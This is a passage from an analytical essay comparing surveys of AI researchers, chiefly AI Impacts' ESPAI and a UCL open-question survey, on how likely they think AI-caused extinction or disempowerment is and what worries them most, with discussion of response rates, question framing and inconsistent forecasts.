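*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the results of AI Impacts' fourth survey, from 2024. Its title suggests that researchers' expected dates had moved closer again. The 2023 survey is still the largest of the four. Researchers answered it in October 2023, at the end of a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed what many people expected of AI.

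### What the respondents answered

The medians hide how widely the answers varied. These are the fuller results for 2023.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

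For the "extremely bad" outcome, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. For the three extinction questions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must be for the loss-of-control question, since only that one had a median of 10%.

The median probability for a catastrophe from losing control of AI was twice the median for a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, even though the first is included in the second and so cannot be more probable. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves, but two random groups of researchers should not differ in this direction. Perhaps mentioning a particular route to disaster made disaster easier to imagine.

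The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question about human extinction or disempowerment. This is surprising, because "extremely bad" sounds like a broader category, and the question about it also told people to assume that HLMI will exist. The format may partly explain the difference, since people who must divide 100% between five outcomes have less left for the worst one than people who can enter any number. Some respondents may also not think of disempowerment as bad. Hans Moravec, who welcomes machines as humanity's heirs, could consistently give a high probability to human disempowerment and a low one to an extremely bad outcome.

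Other surveys have produced lower numbers. Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% from a similar question, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

A researcher who gives 5% may agree with AI-risk advocates about little else. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They also asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was at least 50% for ten of the traits. It was below 50% for taking actions to gain power, the trait that matters most to the argument for extinction.

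Most respondents thus saw a catastrophe as unlikely but not negligible, and many also thought that the public worried for bad reasons. Critics of ESPAI doubt even these findings, some because they think the wrong people answered and others because they think the questions were bad.

### The 85% who did not answer

Non-response bias is a more serious concern than the 15% response rate, which is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

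Thomas Dietterich refused to take part, and Katja Grace accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that a few researchers have declined because of their opinions. In 2024 her team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. From this, Grace roughly guesses that objections of principle might account for 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely.

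Such people could have brought the 2023 median below 5% if they made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. This assumes that all of them would have answered below 5% and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. About 1,560 respondents, or 58%, gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. For the median of all 18,459 researchers with working addresses to be 5% or more, about 49% of non-respondents would have to share that view. If objectors were 10% of non-respondents, 52% of non-respondents would share it, and the median would still be at least 5%. Two out of twelve is 17%, which is above the threshold, but twelve volunteers are weak evidence.

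So the 5% median could hold under moderate non-response bias but not under a large one. Even if every non-respondent put the risk below 5%, some 1,560 published AI researchers, or about 8% of those the team reached, put it at 5% or higher. This refutes the claim that no real AI researcher takes the danger seriously, and unlike Scott Alexander's list of ten, it does not depend on anyone's choice of names.

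As one of several checks for bias, the organisers used public information to compare a random sample of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The shortage of people in Asia probably lowered the risk figures slightly, because respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, while those from Europe and North America gave 5%. The most worrying bias would arise if people who think the subject is nonsense ignored the invitation, and the comparison cannot detect this because public records may not show their opinion.

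A better check is to look at how much respondents said they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", which suggests that committed AI safety specialists were a small minority. AI Impacts found that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most.

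Respondents who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the figure, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to take a survey to warn the world about it. But it also means that many of the answers may have been numbers that came to mind on the spot. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Reflection could make people more worried, or worried people could reflect more, and Grace and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which.

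### Too junior, or from the wrong conferences?

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She told Scientific American that a survey like this was more likely to attract people who get less email or are "keen to have their voices heard", and therefore more junior people.

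She was right that prominent researchers replied less often, but this had little effect on the risk figures. AI Impacts broke down the share of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome.

| Group | Share who gave 5% or more |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Began a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
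| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Very highly cited researchers were almost exactly as likely as the rest to give human extinction a probability of 5% or more. That share was about ten percentage points lower among people with two decades in their field. Someone who trusts veterans most can fairly cite this difference, but nearly half of the veterans still gave 5% or more.

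Mitchell also objected to the choice of venues. AI Impacts had added four for the 2023 survey, but it left out conferences on AI and ethics such as FAccT and AIES, which she called the "top AI venues" for that subject. Adding the four had not changed the results much, since respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. But ethics researchers may well have different priorities, and the survey cannot show what they think.

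### "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance"

The 2022 survey led to the popular slogan that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Critics objected that the slogan rested on a small group. The 10% figure came from the loss-of-control question, which only 162 of the 738 respondents received. People who repeated the slogan were also using the more alarming of two results, since the 149 respondents who got the general question gave a median of 5%.

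The small sample was the lesser problem. With a random sample of 162 people, a result of 50% is usually within about eight percentage points of the true figure. When Grace and colleagues put the same question to 661 people in 2023, the median was again 10% and the mean fell only slightly, from 20.5% to 19.4%. The slogan also had some support from a larger group in 2022, when 48% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more. That share fell to 38% in 2023.

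About half of the AI researchers who answered the survey gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a comparable disempowerment through loss of control of AI. Fewer did so when the question didn't mention loss of control.

### Extinction and disempowerment

The slogan also leaves out disempowerment, as did many newspapers in January 2024. According to Scientific American, their headlines were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The respondents had given one probability for extinction and disempowerment together, and some may have had mainly disempowerment in mind.

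AI Impacts considers this a real limitation. Grace says the team chose the broader phrase to include outcomes that would effectively be the end for humanity even if some people were still alive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that it may be a small part. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and AI researchers she has come across often seem more concerned about things other than extinction.

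In ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or something comparably bad, and the median for extinction alone could be well below that. The distinction matters a great deal for the headline question of how likely researchers think extinction is, though it may not matter much for deciding whether AI is dangerous enough to need precautions.

### Did the questions lead people towards alarm?

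Dietterich argued that when a question tells people to assume HLMI, almost any result can support an alarming conclusion. This is a reasonable complaint about the "extremely bad" question. A respondent who thought HLMI had a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of going terribly wrong if it did, would have had to answer 5%, although the overall risk would be 0.5%.

But the three extinction questions did not tell people to assume HLMI, so a researcher who thought it was impossible could have answered zero. The median answers to these questions were still 5% and 10%, no lower than the median for the question that did tell people to assume HLMI. The assumption therefore cannot explain the survey's alarming results.

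Tim van Erven, who studies machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted doing so. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying the mechanism, the AI's capabilities or the timeframe. He feared that such vague talk drew attention away from more urgent problems. The general version of the question does not specify a mechanism. The version that came closest to naming one, loss of control, got higher answers, which is some evidence that vagueness was not inflating the numbers. A detailed scenario might still have lowered them by making respondents notice how many things would have to go wrong.

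Grace answered that it is worth finding out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. Her survey also asked about more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, and half of the respondents rated these before they reached any mention of extinction. But asking people how probable a disaster is does not show whether they think about it unprompted, and very few researchers named existential risk in response to the open question that Responsible AI UK reported.

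Some critics suspect that the 2023 survey's funding biased its results. Open Philanthropy, which paid for it, is a foundation with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many effective altruists regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money also goes to respondents, in order to reduce bias. Grace adds that it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to bias the results.

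That reply addresses the charge that someone distorted the results. It is less convincing about the choice of subject, since people who care about existential risk are more likely to run and fund a survey that asks about it. The best protection is that others can check the work, because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research has also published papers on both the 2016 and the 2023 surveys.

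### Asking for "1 in X"

A harder problem is that people may not mean 5% when they say it. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some gave a probability. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million.

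A cut of that size would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into about 1 in 20 million. If the same thing happened with AI researchers, one format would suggest that they see a serious danger and the other that they see almost none.

The gap may arise partly because a request for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, where 1% feels like the smallest reasonable answer. The lightning example may also lower estimates by making it seem odd to rate an unfamiliar danger as thousands of times more likely than a familiar one. The experiment changed the examples and the format together, so it does not show which mattered more.

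AI Impacts replies that researchers who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt they had to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and that it is hard to believe these were all clumsy ways of expressing a tiny probability. Grace says that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. She argues that even if others replicate it, it would remain unclear whether people give better answers after reading about lightning.

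The reply about whole numbers shows that rounding cannot explain the 5%. But it doesn't rule out that respondents had no definite belief beforehand, in which case they could have formed one in response to either format. Grace's last point is correct, but if nobody knows which format gets closer to people's real opinions, there is no reason to prefer the percentage format either. The participants in the experiment were also not AI researchers, who work with probabilities every day and may be less influenced by the format. Nobody can be sure until someone tries the "1 in X" version on AI researchers.

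Some of ESPAI's other questions avoided the difficulty by not asking for a number. The survey summarised Stuart Russell's argument about mistaken goals, then asked whether it pointed to an important problem. According to AI Impacts, 5% of the 1,322 people who answered said that the problem was not real, 9% that it was not important, 41% that it was very important, and 13% that it was among the most important problems in the field. The answers are independent evidence that most respondents did not dismiss the worry. They do not show that respondents expected a catastrophe, since a system that pursues the wrong goal can be an important engineering problem without threatening anyone's life.

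### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The most striking inconsistency in the survey is between the dates respondents gave. Some gave a date for HLMI, which covers every task. Others gave a date for "full automation of labor", meaning that for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

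Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The group's forecast was the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
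|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2027.

The 2023 figures put full automation 69 years after HLMI, which makes little sense if respondents took the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans operations, cuts, stitches and talks to families, and a machine that does all of these better and more cheaply than the surgeon has automated surgery. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every job.

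Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several possibilities. The HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the other question did not. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Some may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions.

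The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for full automation, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made full automation seem further away. If so, the later date could be the result of more careful thought, or it could reflect how hard people find it to imagine a machine replacing them.

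The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "full of contradictions". The dates are one example. Another is that 196 respondents gave at least one set of answers in which the probability of something having happened by a given year was lower for later years, which is impossible. The organisers removed those answers. They could not remove the gap between tasks and jobs in the same way, because it is a difference between two groups of people whose individual answers were coherent.

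The same problem affects forecasts of superintelligence. The survey asked how soon after HLMI there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Counting thirty years from 2047 gives better than even odds of superintelligence by 2077. Counting from 2116 instead, on the grounds that HLMI and full automation ought to be the same event, moves the date to 2146.

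Agreement between surveys is weak evidence that the risk figures are accurate. AI Impacts emphasises that the median for a catastrophe has stayed between 5% and 10% across three surveys and four different questions, and calls the finding robust. But the gap between the dates given for tasks and for jobs has also appeared in all three surveys, and at least one of those dates must be badly wrong as a statement of what researchers expect. A question can therefore produce the same misleading answer every time. The four risk questions are also much more alike than the two date questions, since all four ask for a percentage and none makes people work through a concrete case first. Comparing their answers is therefore a less severe test than the one the dates failed.

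The risk answers still have some value. Changing a question's wording can move the answer from 5% to 10%, so a difference of that size isn't meaningful, and neither are small changes from one survey to the next. But the finding that a large share of respondents saw a real chance of catastrophe depends much less on the exact numbers, and it fits their answers about Russell's argument.

The answers to the hundred-year question are hard to interpret. Their median was the same as for the general question, and their mean was only slightly lower, at 14.4% against 16.2%. Taken literally, this means that respondents placed almost all of the danger before 2123. That would make sense for people who expected HLMI in 2047, but it would be stranger for people who expected full automation in 2116. They would have to believe either that AI could overpower humanity before it could do everyone's job, or that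 most of the danger would fall in the seven years after it could. Many respondents may also have paid little attention to the time limit and given the same small number they would have given without it.

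## What do AI researchers worry about most?

Few AI researchers name human extinction as their greatest worry about AI. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of them what worried them most. The researchers wrote about criminals, careless users, fake news and lost jobs far more often than about existential risk, which came up in 3.4% of the answers. In ESPAI, the median researcher gave extinction or a comparable disaster a 5% chance. Both results can be right, because the two surveys asked different questions.

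### The UCL survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues recruited respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). From the papers’ 165,226 authors, the team randomly selected 99,516 and emailed them an invitation and two reminders, offering no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than ESPAI received in 2023. UCL published the first results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

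The sample was broader than ESPAI's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another 20% said it did somewhat. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, but the survey was only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

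The question that drew the most attention was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. The team first tried to sort the answers with software, which didn't help, then read and labelled them by hand, giving each answer up to three of 51 codes. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledged in her article for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

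These were the eight most common codes.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as by criminals | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
| The public's misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias and unfair outcomes | 4.5% |

No single worry dominated. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk came sixteenth. More people complained about hype, and some of them probably had warnings about extinction in mind. One respondent objected to people who see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

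### Could the true figure be higher than 3.4%?

Four other codes might also contain worries about existential risk.

| Code | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with people's interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
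| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is coming and people are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing power as AI systems become more capable |

The five figures add up to 12.0%, so the four extra codes could add at most 8.6 percentage points, and only if no answer had more than one of the five codes. If the codes overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 4.0%, the share for alignment and control alone.

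Some overlap is likely, because the shares for all the listed codes add up to about 137%, or about 1.4 codes per answer. But the four codes about use overlapped only a little. Their shares add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues found at least one of them in nearly 25% of answers. If the five codes in the table overlapped to a similar degree, their combined share would be about 11%.

Not all of those answers were about catastrophe, though. Someone who worries about AI making important decisions may be thinking of hospitals and courts. The answers closest to ESPAI's question, existential risk and disempowerment, total at most 4.4%. On any reasonable reading, then, few researchers named existential risk first, although the share who named any concern about controlling advanced AI could be three times the headline figure.

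Sixteenth place means less than it seems to, because a worry's rank depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. If all five codes were merged, the resulting category could reach 11% or 12% and outrank malicious use, which came first. But merging malicious use with misuse would create a category of up to 20.5%, which would put concerns about use first again.

Answers coded as concerns about use may also include some fears of catastrophe. Karanam noticed that few people who wrote about misuse specified what kind they meant, so a remark about bad actors could refer to spam or to engineered pandemics. But the writer of the team's own example of a worry about malicious use specifically denied being worried about a superintelligence going rogue.

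### Industry, academia and belief in AGI

According to Karanam, researchers in companies and academics named existential risk at the same rate, about 3%. Company researchers might be expected to worry less about extinction than academics because their employers profit from AI, or more because they see the newest systems.

O'Donovan and colleagues did find differences on other subjects between researchers in firms and those at universities and research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), while almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of the other group. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The survey included firms of all kinds, so the comparison can't show what employees of frontier AI companies think.

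Belief in AGI made more difference than type of employer. About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Even among those who thought it inevitable, only 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was mentioned by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, which makes sense, since warnings about AGI are bound to look like hype to people who doubt it will ever exist. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

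O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, much as electricity did. The answers partly support this conclusion, because most respondents worried about ordinary harms. But a person can worry about fake news today and still expect superintelligence later, and half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. The AGI finding is rather vague, because the team did not define the term and, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, did not ask when it would arrive.

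### What was the response rate?

O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. Katja Grace puts it at 4%. They counted people at different stages.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

In her October 2025 defence of ESPAI's methods, written for AI Impacts, Grace compared UCL's 4% response rate with ESPAI's 15%. This was a little unfair, because the 15% included everyone who answered at least one question. About 14% finished ESPAI, and the matching figure for UCL is 5.3%.

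Dead email addresses may account for some of the remaining gap. ESPAI's response rate leaves them out, but O'Donovan and colleagues divided by everyone they had invited. In a similar survey, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), 17% of the emails bounced. If the same share of UCL's emails bounced, 6.5% of the people it reached finished the survey. ESPAI's response rate would still be about twice as high, which is not surprising given that it paid people $50 and UCL paid them nothing.

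Grace also criticised UCL for apparently excluding 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. This implies that about 1,060 people finished the survey without giving formal consent, which is surprisingly many. But missing consent would be a proper reason to exclude them, and it gives no cause to suspect that the team removed people for their opinions.

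Her complaint that UCL had not been open about whom it invited is weaker now that the 2026 paper gives the categories, the dates and the method of random selection. Her strongest criticism is that UCL reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that the people who answered are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but unlike Grace's team, they don't compare those people with the ones who didn't answer.

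Only a very large bias would overturn the main result, though. Existential risk would be the greatest worry of 10% of everyone invited only if nonrespondents would name it about three times as often as respondents did. That seems unlikely, because people who mainly fear extinction have more reason than most to fill in a survey about AI's effects.

### Should surveys ask for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL chose an open question partly because they objected to ESPAI's approach. In their view, ESPAI treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and asked them for forecasts that nobody can make. Asking for the probability of extinction also assumes in advance which danger matters, so a respondent who thinks the real problem is surveillance can't say so. The team adds that such surveys hide how uncertain researchers are and how much they disagree.

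The point about choosing the danger in advance is sound, and it explains why the UCL study produced findings that ESPAI could not. The charge of hiding disagreement is weaker, because ESPAI's respondents gave very different probabilities and Grace's team published the whole range. It was mostly other people who reduced the results to a single number. A probability is also one way to express uncertainty, since someone who answers 5% is not claiming to know what will happen.

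O’Donovan and colleagues also rely on an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. They say that their results support it, but what they mainly found was that researchers' worries differ, and a group of people can disagree while each of them feels quite sure. On one question where they report how many people answered "don't know", about the data that companies use to train AI, only 5% of researchers did so, compared with 25% of the British public. (The public is more than one step removed from AI research, so this doesn't refute the idea either.)

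Grace agrees that researchers' forecasts are unreliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, they show that some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk. People have often said that nobody in the field does, which would be a strong reason for calm if it were true. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on someone's view of how large the harms and benefits will be. Grace prefers the open guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

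Grace's first reason seems sound even if the forecasts are poor. Her second is less convincing for extinction, because a guess that changes greatly with the wording of the question may not improve anyone's decision. At best, such a guess can show that the question deserves more careful study, which is how Grace recommends using the answers.

AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. UCL's team began by wanting to give the public more say over AI research, and ended by recommending that policymakers address present harms instead of speculating about future ones. Each team asked about what it thought important, which is a good reason to read the two surveys together.

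### How 3% and 5% can both be right

A computer vision researcher might write "fake videos at election time" when asked in the UCL survey what one thing most worries her about AI. She has already seen some and is almost certain there will be more. She might answer 5% when asked in ESPAI for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, because she thinks this unlikely but can't rule it out.

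A researcher can give existential risk a 5% probability and still worry more about something else. Respondents to the UCL survey named their main worry, while respondents to ESPAI estimated how likely one particular disaster was. If a hundred researchers with this view took both surveys, none would name existential risk in the UCL survey, and the median probability in ESPAI would be 5%.

The real survey results are compatible in the same way. Suppose the two surveys reached similar populations, 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk, and half give it a probability of at least 5%. Then at least 47% of researchers give it at least a 5% probability but worry more about something else.

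UCL's survey also contains direct evidence that a worry can be widespread and still rarely come first. Respondents also got a list of possible harms and could tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, but misinformation came up in only 8.8% of answers to the open question. So the open question's results don't mean that only 9% of AI researchers are concerned about misinformation, or that only 3% are concerned about existential risk.

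An AI-risk advocate might still find the imaginary researcher's answers odd. A 5% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 400 million deaths, which is far worse than any plausible number of fake videos. The advocate might argue that if the researcher believes the 5% figure, it should be her greatest worry.

She may not really believe the number, and gave it only because someone asked. This must be true of some of ESPAI's respondents, since many had hardly thought about the subject before. Another possibility is that people tend to worry about things that are happening now, or that they know how to do something about, rather than ranking their worries by probability times harm. She may also have been thinking mainly of disempowerment, which she might consider less terrible than extinction. The two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody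 asked the same people both questions.

The UCL result shows that existential risk is not what most researchers think of first, though someone who had seen only ESPAI's medians might have assumed it was. Some headlines implied that researchers dismiss existential risk, but the result does not show this.

### High hopes and high risks

Tech Brew reports that 54% of UCL's respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. The two groups agreed much more closely on what the harms were. Both ranked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime in their top three. The fourth was a loss of social contact for researchers and worse customer service for the public.

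Luye Bao and two colleagues found a similar pattern among 2,352 scientists at American institutions who had published on AI. Bao ran the survey in March and April 2022, and the three published their comparison with the public in 2025. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao's dissertation gives some of the average ratings, next to those from a 2020 survey of the American public.

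| Possible effect of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The scientists thought the harms were about as likely as the public did, but they thought the benefits were much more likely. The people who understood AI best expected the same problems as everyone else, which counts against the common idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it.

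Bao and colleagues then sorted respondents by their pattern of answers. In the 2025 results reported by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists was "ambivalent", meaning they expected both large benefits and large risks. This group included 40.9% of scientists and 21.2% of the public. A further 20.6% of scientists were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 25.3% of the public.

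The exact group sizes depend on the method. The dissertation used answers from almost the same scientists. Its ambivalent group was also 41%, but its sceptical group was 21%. The finding that many scientists are ambivalent is therefore more secure than any claim about how few are sceptical.

None of the ten effects was extinction, so this survey can't show how many scientists feared it. But it helps explain why so many of ESPAI's optimists still saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues also found that 59% of the respondents who leaned towards bad outcomes gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. Such mixed views make it hard to sort these respondents into optimists and doomers.

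The Pew Research Center also compared experts with the public in 2024, using in-depth interviews and two surveys, one of them nationally representative of American adults (*Methodology*, 2025). McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that the 1,013 experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
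| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 73% | 23% |

The gap is striking, but it is weak evidence of how experts view existential risk. An AI expert may well expect AI to bring a higher salary and more interesting work, and also see a small chance that it ends in disaster. The question about jobs also covered only the next 20 years. Experts and the public were both sceptical about AI's role in news and elections, which fits the high ranking of misinformation in UCL's results.

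### Will bigger models lead to AGI?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose Fellows Oren Etzioni polled in 2016, asked its members a question that bears indirectly on the danger. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, and the panel also sought the wider community's views. The panel's report (AAAI, 2025) has chapters on AGI, on ethics and safety, and on the gap between how people perceive AI and what it can do.

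The panel's survey had 475 respondents. Teun van der Weij notes that 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* took this to mean that researchers largely doubted current methods.

That is a fair summary, but the question covered only one route to AGI, so the 76% did not necessarily think AGI impossible or even remote. Someone who expected a new method to succeed within ten years would also have answered "unlikely". This reading is plausible because, at about the same time, half of UCL's respondents thought AGI inevitable, although UCL surveyed a different group and did not define AGI.

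The answer also has no direct bearing on how dangerous AGI would be. If today's methods are a dead end, there may be more time to prepare, but safety research on today's systems might be less useful for whatever replaces them.

### Answers that may be out of date

All four surveys are old by the standards of AI. Scientists answered Bao's, the oldest, more than half a year before ChatGPT came out. UCL's closed in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

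AAAI's 76% figure is probably the least reliable guide to opinion in 2026. Since the survey, AI has solved mathematical problems that researchers had expected to take it decades, so the figure is now much weaker evidence that AGI is far away. This doesn't prove the respondents wrong, because developers changed their training methods as well as making models bigger, and "current AI approaches" no longer means what it did in 2024.

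Some of the worries in UCL's survey are also outdated. One respondent was troubled that people failed to recognise AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another wrote "Nothing, it's just a software", and about 1% feared that progress might stall. Of those who answered, the 5.1% who complained of hype and the 4.0% who complained of AI's poor performance may have changed their minds too. The more common worries, about criminals, fake news and jobs, would tend to become more serious as AI improves.

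It is harder to guess how the 3.4% figure has changed. If progress has persuaded more researchers that AGI is coming, more of them may now put existential risk first. But only 5% of those who already thought AGI inevitable in 2024 named existential risk or alignment. If every researcher now shared that belief and answered as that group did, the share would still be only about 5%. It could rise further only if researchers had also become more afraid of AGI itself or had begun to expect it much sooner.

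## How far do AI safety specialists differ from other researchers, and why?

AI safety specialists think a catastrophe is much more likely than other AI researchers do. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in the field, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published 59 answers, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The most similar question in ESPAI, about the next hundred years, had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

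Even the least worried of the 59 leaders said 5%, the same as the median researcher in ESPAI. A quarter of the leaders said 50% or more, and nine said at least 70%.

The 25% is not the probability that AI will kill everyone, though. The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

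The 59 also do not represent everyone who works on AI safety, because the organisers chose the guests and published answers only from those who consented. One critic guessed that the invited circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject.

### Specialists disagree with one another too

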